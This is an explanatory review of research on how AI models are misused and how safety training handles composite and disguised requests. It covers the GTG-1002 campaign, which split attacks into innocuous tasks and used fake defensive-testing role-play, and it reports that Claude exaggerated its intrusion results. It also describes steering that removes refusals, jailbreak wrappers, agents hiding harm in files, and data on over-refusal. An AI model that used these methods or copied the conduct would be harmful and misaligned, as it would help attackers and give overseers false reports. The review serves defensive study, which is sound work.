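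The operators built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude without revealing the wider purpose. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. The story was plausible because companies do pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

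In its full report, Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude's cooperation, while its shorter post lists the division into small tasks first. Neither document describes a test that separates their effects, so it is unclear how much each method contributed.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to intrusion, which took perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. At the busiest point Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The post originally said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.)

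Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and Claude exaggerated its results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

In sworn testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, explained how the company found the campaign. The attackers had spread the work over many accounts. One of Anthropic's automated detection systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Staff then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as they identified them.

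### Doubts about the report

heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that several independent security experts questioned Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* summarises one objection, that Anthropic had played down the human role and described little beyond the known fact that AI speeds up attacks. Another objection was that outsiders couldn't use or check the findings. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the report included no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders can search for in their own records.

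Graham's testimony a month later answered some of the criticism. He said that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers, and he agreed that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques and still needed people at the main decision points. The 80% to 90% estimate still rests on records that only Anthropic holds. It is also compatible with the critics' view of the human role, since a few human decisions can matter more than hours of automated work.

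Anthropic's next major report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered cases up to August 2026 and did include indicators. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the report, although it gave no overall figures for how much misuse the company detects.

### Why checking each part fails

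Suppose a potter publishes her home address so that customers can find her studio. In another post, she mentions that she will be abroad until the 20th. Each post is harmless alone, but a burglar who reads both knows where to go and when.

A rule that judges each post separately can either allow both, which allows the dangerous combination, or ban one, which also stops people who would have published only that one. Making the rule more accurate doesn't help, because neither post is harmful on its own.

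The scoring methods that work on ordinary bundles fail here too. If each of two components has a 1% chance of being harmful by itself, the highest score is 1%, and the chance that at least one is harmful is about 2%. Both figures stay the same even if combining the components is certain to cause harm.

This limit applies only when the parts are judged separately. A model that reads both parts together can notice the danger, as the agents booking a hot tub for a pregnant client could have. But in the GTG-1002 campaign, no single instance of Claude had all the parts. Lee concludes in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that oversight has to connect related activity instead of evaluating each action in isolation.

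However, connecting the tasks would not have settled every case. Copying a company's database is theft unless the company has agreed to a security test. Someone could read every request in the campaign and still need to know whether the targets had agreed.

### Teaching a model to refuse a combination

*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Here the two parts are a picture and a question. In one example, a user who is very cold sends a picture of a fire and asks for the warmest spot to put their hands in. The picture and the question are each innocent, but a model that combines them carelessly will tell the user to put their hands in the flames.

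To teach models to avoid this, Lee and colleagues took 700 ordinary photographs and had another model write two questions for each, one harmless with the photograph and one harmful only in combination with it. They paired the first with a helpful answer and the second with a refusal, which gave 1,400 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Because each photograph appears with both an answer and a refusal, a model can't do well by refusing whenever it sees, say, a fire.

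The pairs could still teach a model to refuse because of a question's wording alone, since each dangerous question appears only with the photograph that makes it dangerous. Adding a third example, with the same question and a safe photograph, would discourage that.

The table compares this training with Pragma-VL, a more elaborate method that uses reinforcement learning and a dataset of about 123,000 items. "Safe" is the share of safe answers to dangerous combinations in SIUO, a separate benchmark, and "refused" is the share of harmless prompts from another test set that the model refused.

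| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: safe | Refused | LLaVA-1.5-7B: safe | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 0.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,400 paired examples | 69.5% | 7.0% | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| Pragma-VL, with drift penalty | 59.9% | 41.0% | 64.3% | 23.4% |
| Pragma-VL, without drift penalty | 61.1% | 42.3% | 68.9% | 25.0% |

The paired examples produced more safe answers and far fewer needless refusals. They were written specifically for this kind of harm, which gave them an advantage over Pragma-VL's broader data. Still, the result shows that a small model can learn to respond to a combination without refusing most harmless prompts.

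Lee and colleagues then tested how firmly the models had learned this. They defined a refusal margin, R, as the average log-probability of some typical openings of a refusal minus that of some typical openings of a compliant answer. A positive R means that the model leans towards refusing. To isolate the effect of the combination, they compared four cases:

ξ = R(both) − R(image only) − R(question only) + R(neither)

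"Both" means the original image and question, which are dangerous together. In the other three cases, the image, the question, or both are replaced with something harmless. Suppose R is −4 when both are replaced, −3 when only the fire image is kept, −3.5 when only the question about warmth is kept, and 2 when both are kept. The fire image adds 1 and the question adds 0.5, so their separate effects would raise R only to −2.5, and the model would comply. The remaining 4.5 is ξ, the part of the refusal that comes from the combination. If a rule scores the parts separately and adds the scores, ξ is always zero.

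The researchers used 80 examples to calculate which change to the model's internal state would affect ξ most, then pushed the state in the opposite direction. The share of safe answers fell to 18.7% on Qwen and 23.8% on LLaVA, compared with 67.8% and 64.4% after a push in a random direction. Nearly all the answers were still coherent. The same change weakened refusals of openly harmful text, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal share some internal mechanisms.

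Simpler methods didn't work. Some found internal directions that distinguished dangerous combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly, but removing those directions hardly changed the answers. As in the roleplay experiments, recognising harm was partly separate from refusing it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that their lightweight training was shallower than Pragma-VL's, because steering lowered their Qwen model's safety by 64.7 points and that of the two Pragma-VL versions by 54.9 and 57.1. But their model started with a higher safety rate, and relative to the rates in the table, all three models lost about 92% or 93% of their safe answers. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because a 64.7-point drop is larger than the 18.7% result implies. This kind of steering requires access to a model's internal activity, so it mainly threatens open-weight models.

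### When the wording doesn't reveal the intent

Sometimes a request is harmful because of the user's purpose, which may not appear in the prompt. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to act as filters and rate how likely each request was to be an attempt to get harmful output. The filters let through 2% of attacks that hid a request in computer code, but 75% of attacks that were framed around the past, which look like ordinary history questions.

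The researchers then had another model surround each harmful request with realistic detail. One version of this attack passed the filters 96% of the time on average, and without a filter it produced an answer judged unsafe 95% of the time. The judge marked an answer unsafe if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so some of those answers may have been acceptable.

This experiment does not fully support the paper's title. When Xu and colleagues gave two of the filters a description of the attack, only 8% to 25% of the requests in the same test set got through, so most of them had recognisable features. But the researchers did not measure how many honest requests the improved filters would block, so the result does not show that the filters can tell harmful requests from honest ones.

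If an honest and a malicious user send the same words, no filter can tell them apart from the request alone. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven requests of this kind. When someone who suspected a partner of manipulation asked about common gaslighting tactics, 49.5% wanted the model to answer and 12.6% wanted it to refuse. When someone asked how hackers had broken into a website in the news, 23.2% favoured an answer and 34.7% a refusal. Support for refusal was highest, at 72.6%, for a parent's request for the names of pornographic sites to block. Two-thirds of the respondents said a model had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate.

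A simple calculation shows what such a decision depends on. Suppose a fraction m of the people who send a certain request are malicious, an answer gives each honest user a benefit B, and each malicious user does harm H with it. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − m) · B > m · H

If 1% of the senders are malicious, refusing is better only when the harm from answering a malicious sender is more than 99 times the benefit of answering a legitimate one. A model can improve the balance with an answer that keeps most of the benefit and little of the harm, which is the idea behind training that judges outputs instead of intent. A company can also use information outside the request, such as the user's history or identity, to estimate how likely the user is to be malicious.

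### Context, identity and the cost to defenders

Security work makes this problem especially hard, because defenders need many of the same skills and tools as attackers. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe two prompts that ask for identical actions: finding files likely to contain passwords in a company's cloud storage, copying them and clearing the activity logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other because of a different introduction. Since an attacker can write any introduction, the researchers, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, propose ignoring stated intent and rating each request on five properties:

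- Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- Offensive risk is the harm that could follow if the user were an attacker.
- Technical complexity is the level of expertise the answer would supply.
- Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- Expected frequency is how often legitimate users make such requests.

A developer can turn these ratings into rules, but strict rules can block many legitimate requests. One example policy allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that this policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. It would also block some ordinary ones. Linder and colleagues rate a question about making a script run whenever someone logs in to Windows as low in risk and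 quite common among legitimate users, but negligible in defensive benefit. Under this policy, a system administrator who asked that question would get a refusal.

The framework also has the weakness that GTG-1002 exploited. It rates a request to find security flaws in a program as a minimal contribution to an attack. If the request also asks for code that exploits the flaws, the rating rises to a meaningful contribution, and adding a search for victims raises it to full or nearly full automation. An attacker can keep the ratings of some steps low by requesting them separately. Linder and colleagues therefore call their framework necessary but not sufficient, and recommend adding controls that consider many prompts together.

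Context from earlier requests would help detect attacks split across several requests, but a system that flags a suspicious sequence of steps will also flag honest testers. A professional who tests a client's defences goes through many of the same steps as a spy, often with the same tools. Each developer also sees only the activity on its own service unless others share what they find, as Anthropic says it did.

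Linder and colleagues suggest tiers of access, from basic registration to full identity checks, with fewer restrictions for verified professionals. In the calculation above, verification lowers m for that group, so a model can answer riskier questions. But students, volunteers and small organisations may find it harder to qualify, and a well-funded group might obtain or steal a verified account. Verifying a security tester's identity also doesn't establish that the owner of a particular system has agreed to the test. To confirm that, the company would need evidence of permission for each target, which would give honest testers more paperwork and delay them when they are responding to an attack.

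## Rewarding the safe part of an answer: OpenAI's safe-completion training

If a model decides whether to help by judging the user's intent, a small change of wording can reverse its decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of two prompts that ask OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise, but refused the slightly more suspicious one in a single sentence. A user who got the refusal could have tried the other wording.

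OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5 differently, using safe-completion training. This method evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. When GPT-5 was asked the engineering version of the firework question, it declined to give the figures and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. It also offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers.

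This approach suits composite requests better than a choice between full compliance and refusal, because it allows an answer that completes only the legitimate part.

### Teaching the policy and three kinds of answer

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI had used for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. In ordinary RLHF, developers may use a written safety policy to label training data, but the model never sees the policy and has to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

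1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, collect the model's reasoning and answers, and then remove the system prompt from the saved examples.
3. They fine-tune the model on these examples. The reasoning refers to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn the rules themselves.
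4. They use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, with a reward model that has access to the policy.

Yuan and colleagues changed how the model chooses an answer in the second step and how it earns reward in the fourth. Under deliberative alignment, the model had to decide whether to comply or refuse. The new version has three options:

- A direct answer fully addresses a harmless request.
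- A safe completion gives high-level guidance without operational detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it outright.
- A refusal with redirection gives a brief reason and constructive alternatives, when the model can't safely fulfil any part of the request.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, the model refused any prompt that looked too much like a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not detailed instructions.

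Intent still matters in one case, when the user clearly states an intention to cause harm. The model should then refuse even if the policy would otherwise allow the information. For example, it might refuse to sort a customer list for someone who said he was about to defraud the people on it. That seems reasonable, because a list sorted by town could help with the fraud.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

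During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer fully follows the policy, 0 if it contains a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for borderline, minor violations. The helpfulness score, h, can be high because the answer does what the user asked or because it helps indirectly, with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

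r = h × s

Suppose a user asks the model to sort the customer list and write the phishing email, without saying they plan to commit fraud. The table gives invented scores for three possible answers and compares the product with a weighted sum, h + λs, where λ sets how much safety counts.

| Answer | h | s | Product | Sum, λ = 0.2 | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the list and write the email | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
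| Refuse everything | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Sort the list and decline the email | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The product gives the highest reward for sorting the list and declining the email. The sum ranks that answer above full compliance only if λ is more than 0.3, the helpfulness lost by leaving out the email.

An inseparable request, such as the translation of a blackmail letter, needs a larger λ. If the best safe answer is a helpful refusal with h = 0.2, it scores higher than full compliance under the sum only if λ exceeds 0.8. With λ at 0.5, training would teach the model to decline the phishing email but translate the blackmail letter. The product avoids this problem because an answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is.

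A reward that sums several terms can be sensitive to their weights. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training models that handle both images and text, using separate reward terms for safety, helpfulness, needless refusals and efficiency. When the weights on safety and needless refusals were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The researchers settled on a much larger weight for safety.

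The product has its own weakness because it gives partial credit for minor violations. If the safety model treated the phishing email as borderline and gave the full answer a safety score of 0.8, that answer would earn a reward of 0.8, more than the 0.7 for leaving the email out. For the blackmail letter, full compliance would beat a refusal at any safety score above 0.2. The method therefore depends on the safety model scoring real harm close to zero.

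*SAVeR²* (2026) uses a stricter rule. A safe answer earns 0.5, a safe answer that is also useful earns 1, and anything else earns 0. This removes the incentive to include a minor violation. But minor and severe violations both earn 0, so the rule doesn't reward a model for making a violation less harmful. A bare refusal would earn 0.5 under this rule, though *SAVeR²* scores needless refusals separately.

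The credit assignment problem remains whichever rule developers choose. Fine-tuning the model on three kinds of answer beforehand should at least make it more likely to write partial answers that training can reinforce.

### A limit on average harm

Developers can also set a limit on harm and let training find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model, R, on people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model, C, on their judgements of harm. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost, but it is hard to enforce that for every answer a model might write. Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

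maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

Here x, y and E mean the same as in the standard RLHF objective, and the number d makes the limit stricter or looser.

To apply the limit, training multiplies the cost by a weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, so harmful answers lose more reward, and falls once the model is within the limit, so helpfulness counts for more.

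Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable weight. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early open model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated its answers more helpful. The later rounds added prompts from red-teaming, so the improvement wasn't due to the weighting method alone.

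A limit on the average cost can allow a rare but very harmful answer. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which is within the limit if d is zero. If λ has fallen close to zero by then, training will barely penalise the harmful answer. OpenAI instead multiplies each answer's helpfulness and safety scores, so a severe violation gets zero reward no matter how safe the other answers are.

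### When the safety grader makes mistakes

All these methods rely on a grader to detect the harm. Suppose the safety model misses the phishing email with probability m and gives the answer a score of 1 whenever it does. Sorting the list and writing the email then earns m on average, because h is 1. Declining to write the email earns 0.7, so full compliance earns more only if m is above 0.7, and a grader that missed the harm that often would be of little use.

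For the blackmail letter, the best safe answer gets a reward of only 0.2, so full compliance is rewarded more on average once the miss rate m is above 0.2. A miss rate of 20% is quite plausible for disguised harm. One of Google DeepMind's best cyberattack probes missed 42% of requests rewritten as stories, although harm is easier to detect from the finished answer, which the reward model reads, than from the request alone, which is all the probe reads.

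A weighted sum can tolerate more missed harm if λ is large. With λ at 10, full compliance gets a higher average reward only if m is above 0.97 for the phishing request or 0.92 for the blackmail letter. But a large λ also increases the penalty for false alarms. Suppose the grader sometimes wrongly gives a safety score of 0 to the answer that sorts the list and declines the email, but never does this to a full refusal. With λ at 10, refusing everything gets a higher average reward once this error occurs more than 5% of the time. With the product, the error rate must exceed about 71%. The product therefore does more to encourage partial help, but it is more vulnerable to harm that the grader misses.

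### Safe completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning the request seemed legitimate but could also serve a harmful purpose. The researchers made two comparisons. The controlled one was between two models that resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and were meant to differ only in safety training. The other was between o3, which had refusal training, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.

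In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts overall. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, which Yuan and colleagues think probably involved less severe harm. Among safe answers, helpfulness, rated from 1 to 4, rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious prompts.

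The gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could gain a full point just by adding safety advice to its refusals. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale, and an answer that gives no direct help but teaches the user about safety scores 2.

GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But these models also differ in design, training data and general ability. Since the two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on malicious prompts, much of the 10-point gain may come from those other differences. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models learn safe completion more effectively, and the comparison can't rule this out.

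The researchers also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its overall rate of answers with moderate or high risk was at least 65% lower. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on the biology prompts, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

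Human ratings supported these results. Reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy, so they weren't simply repeating the judgement of the company's graders. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%. For GPT-5 and o3, the safety figures were 90% and 85%, and the helpfulness figures were 56% and 32%. For these reviewers, at least, the main benefit was more helpful answers at a similar or slightly better level of safety.

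None of this specifically tests composite requests. Each prompt gets a single label for intent, even if it asks for one harmless thing and one harmful thing. The helpfulness scale also gives a score of 3 both for completing part of a request and for offering good alternatives. A model could earn that score by declining to write the phishing email and suggesting an honest newsletter, without sorting the list. The training reward is similarly ambiguous, because h can come from either direct or indirect help.

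### How well models give partial help

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models adjust their help when the task stays the same but the apparent intent changes. It used 115 sets of prompts, each with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Its main score works much like OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety. A safe answer scores between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, and an unsafe answer scores 0.

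GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of the 20 models, 0.56, compared with 0.42 overall. A score of 1 isn't a realistic target, because a model can often give little safe help with a malicious prompt. On dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average was 0.48.

The models lost points on dual-use prompts mostly by giving unsafe answers. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, its score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. Scores also depended heavily on the kind of answer, as the table shows.

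| Answer to a dual-use prompt | Share of answers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level discussion of the original topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

The high rate for high-level discussion is a problem for OpenAI's method, in which a safe completion is high-level guidance without operational detail. A general explanation can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. Uppaal and colleagues recommend turning the request into a safer task and giving concrete help with it.

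The evidence for this advice is suggestive but not conclusive, because the models chose how to answer and may have kept to high-level discussion when the prompt was especially risky. Asking the same model for both kinds of answer to every prompt would make a fairer comparison.

Wording still mattered a great deal. The models gave safe answers to all five versions of a dual-use prompt 53.2% of the time, unsafe answers to all five 21.4% of the time, and a mixture 25.4% of the time. Most of these models come from companies other than OpenAI, but GPT-5.4 was sensitive to wording too. Its scores typically varied by 0.27 across the five versions, but by only 0.08 among its safe answers, so rewording mainly changed whether the answer was safe.

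Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 usually chose a restricted answer or a refusal. It could identify the right kind of answer but had not given it, much like the models that recognised a harmful request and complied anyway.

The scores are somewhat uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own. In a check on dual-use prompts, the automatic harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while individual people differed from the other reviewers by 0.56.

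In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) use something closer to a composite request. They ask models that accept images to describe a picture that contains a written harmful request. In one example, the request is for effective ways to end one's life. A safe completion describes the picture and responds to the danger, in this case by expressing concern and suggesting where to find help. The table gives results for four OpenAI models, the last of which came out before safe-completion training.

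| Model | Answered directly | Refused, redirected or warned | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 88.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 85.5% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 Nano did best of the 18 models tested, and the three GPT-5 models averaged 7.9%. Ren and colleagues conclude that models are poor at safe completion. These low rates exaggerate the problem, because the pictures contain harmful requests, not instructions for carrying them out, so a model that just reports the text gives the user nothing dangerous. It does omit a warning, which could matter a lot for someone who is suicidal but seems unnecessary for someone who wants to know what a picture says.

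The safe completions in the table are a subset of the answers in the column before it, so comparing the two columns is more informative than reading the safe completions alone. When the GPT-5 models gave answers that were not classified as direct, they still described the picture in 78% to 89% of cases, while GPT-4.1 almost never did. This is what we would expect if safe-completion training had taught the newer models to finish the harmless part of a task, although the two generations differ in many other ways. The GPT-5 rates may be too low, because Ren and colleagues looked for safe completions only among answers that their judges had not classified as direct.

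### Harm outside the final answer

The reward models that Yuan and colleagues describe are given only the prompt and the final response. In a chat, the final response is usually all that the user receives. But an agent can put harmful data in a file and then end with a harmless reply, as some agents have done when completing unfinished programs. The safety model would then give a score of 1, and the helpfulness model might reward the agent for finishing the task. In the earlier calculation, m would be close to 1, and full compliance would earn a higher reward for both separable and inseparable requests.

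OpenAI has since extended its tests to cover a model's actions as well as its final response, in evaluations that the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "Agentic Safe Completions". They use difficult cases based on real conversations, and Astra avoided harmful actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas it improved to make Astra better aligned. But the evaluations measure the finished model, so they don't show that the training reward covers actions too.

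Another change again gives more weight to the user's likely intent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who send the same request may get different answers. This can protect against known attackers without making the model less helpful to everyone else, but users OpenAI flags by mistake will get less help with legitimate work.

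Other researchers have trained agents with rewards that cover the whole run. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compares complete records of an agent's tool use. It ranks safe tool use above progress made by unsafe means, and early refusal above abandoning the task late.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) uses automatic checks to find rule violations anywhere in an agent's history, and takes away part of the task reward if there are any. Under restricted permissions, agents trained this way completed the task safely in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% for the original model and 25.0% for a model trained only to complete tasks. The last result suggests that training can make an agent much less safe when the reward ignores how it reaches its goal. However, the training tasks always included a permitted way to finish, so the agents didn't need to learn when to leave a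 task undone because its permitted and forbidden parts can't be separated.

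## Training for the same answer with and without the disguise

Consistency training needs much less outside judgement than safe-completion training, which relies on graders that can recognise harm in a finished answer. It assumes that the model already responds well to a plain request, and trains it to respond the same way when the request is disguised. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

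They applied it to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In both cases, the model answers well until someone adds text that should make no difference.

### Matching the words or the internal activity

The simpler variant is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had developed to reduce sycophancy. The model answers the plain prompt, and the developer saves that answer as a target. The developer then fine-tunes the model to write the same answer after the wrapped prompt, which contains the request and its disguise. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

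L_BCT = − Σ log π_θ( yₜ | p_wrapped, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Here yₜ is token t of the saved answer, π_θ is the model in training, and the sum covers the whole answer. A token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if the model assigns it 1%. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model generates its own targets.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the model's internal activity instead of its words:

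L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖ h_θ,t,l(p_wrapped) − h_start,t,l(p_plain) ‖²

The vector h represents the text so far at token t and layer l. The subscript "start" marks the model before training, whose vectors stay fixed as targets. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between the two vectors. ACT doesn't use the answer. It compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training at every position was unstable.

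A preliminary test suggested this could work. The researchers copied the plain prompt's vectors into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49% without the copying.

### Results on jailbreaks

For training data, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped each one in several ways. They used roleplay, added prefixes and suffixes, and hid requests in long lists of benign ones. They kept a pair only if the model refused the plain version and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model.

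They compared the two variants against ordinary fine-tuning on an older model's answers and against DPO, which trained the model to prefer the answer it gave to the plain prompt over the one it gave to the wrapped prompt. The first table gives attack success rates, averaged over two sets of jailbreaks.

| Model | Before | ACT | BCT | Older model's answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% | 19% | 9% | not tested | 12% |
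| Gemma 2 27B | 58% | 19% | 10% | not tested | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 58% | 27% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 48% | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 38% | 6% | 13% | 6% |

The second gives the share of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that the models answered, also averaged over two test sets.

| Model | Before | ACT | BCT | Older model's answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
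| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 82% | 80% | not tested | 76% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84% | 85% | 81% | not tested | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 95% | 89% | 83% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% | 97% | 91% | 77% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 76% | 85% | 74% |

BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT, but it also caused more needless refusals, especially on Gemini. On both Gemma 3 models, ordinary fine-tuning on an older model's answers stopped more attacks than BCT but caused more refusals of harmless prompts. On Gemini, it stopped fewer attacks and caused fewer of these refusals. These methods seem to balance safety and helpfulness differently, and neither is clearly better.

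The refusal figures come from 191 prompts, all chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the table suggests. The researchers also didn't add examples of harmless prompts with helpful answers, which developers normally include to prevent needless refusals.

### Why older answers can make worse targets

Many developers reuse fine-tuning data from earlier models. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways this data can go stale, one of which is specification staleness, where the developer's rules change but the saved answers still follow the old ones. For example, a company that switched from flat refusals to partial help would have to replace its old refusals. In consistency training, the targets are the model's own answers to plain requests, so once those answers change, the targets change too.

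Capability staleness occurs when a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's answers and learns to write worse ones. In the sycophancy experiment, the old answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%. After BCT, its accuracy was 89.1%.

That is an extreme case, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was much older and came from another company, so its style differed too. In the jailbreak experiment, the old answers came from the previous generation of the same family, and models trained on them scored only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU than models trained with BCT. An answer that is one generation old may be nearly as good a training target as a new one if the rules haven't changed.

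### Follow-up work in 2026

Later results are mixed. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that BCT completely removed the extra compliance caused by prefilled answers in two open models. ACT didn't help there, because the prefilled words come after the prompt, which doesn't change. But on ClearHarm, one of the jailbreak sets in the original study, attacks on their Gemma 3 27B succeeded 51% of the time after BCT, compared with 49% before. Irpan and colleagues had reported a fall from 76% to 11% for the same model. The starting rates differ, so the two tests weren't identical, but the gap between the results is still large.

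Training for consistency in one situation can also make a model less safe in another. When Gautam and colleagues trained the model to stay calm while a user kept rejecting its work, the attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, addressed a weakness of saved answers, which never show the model its own current mistakes. In their method, the model in training writes an answer to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores each token:

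δₜ = log π_θ( yₜ | p_wrapped, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ) − log π_start( yₜ | p_plain, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

If the first model gives an agreeable opening word a probability of 50% and the frozen copy gives it 1%, δ is about 3.9, and training makes the word less likely.

The researchers tested this against an attacking model that they had trained separately against each target and that had up to 40 attempts per request. It succeeded at least once on 94% to 100% of requests to the undefended models. With BCT, the rates were 17% on Qwen3-4B and 12% on Qwen3-8B, and with the new method they were 0% and 1%. (The paper's main text gives BCT lower rates, 12% and 4%, but the new method did better either way.)

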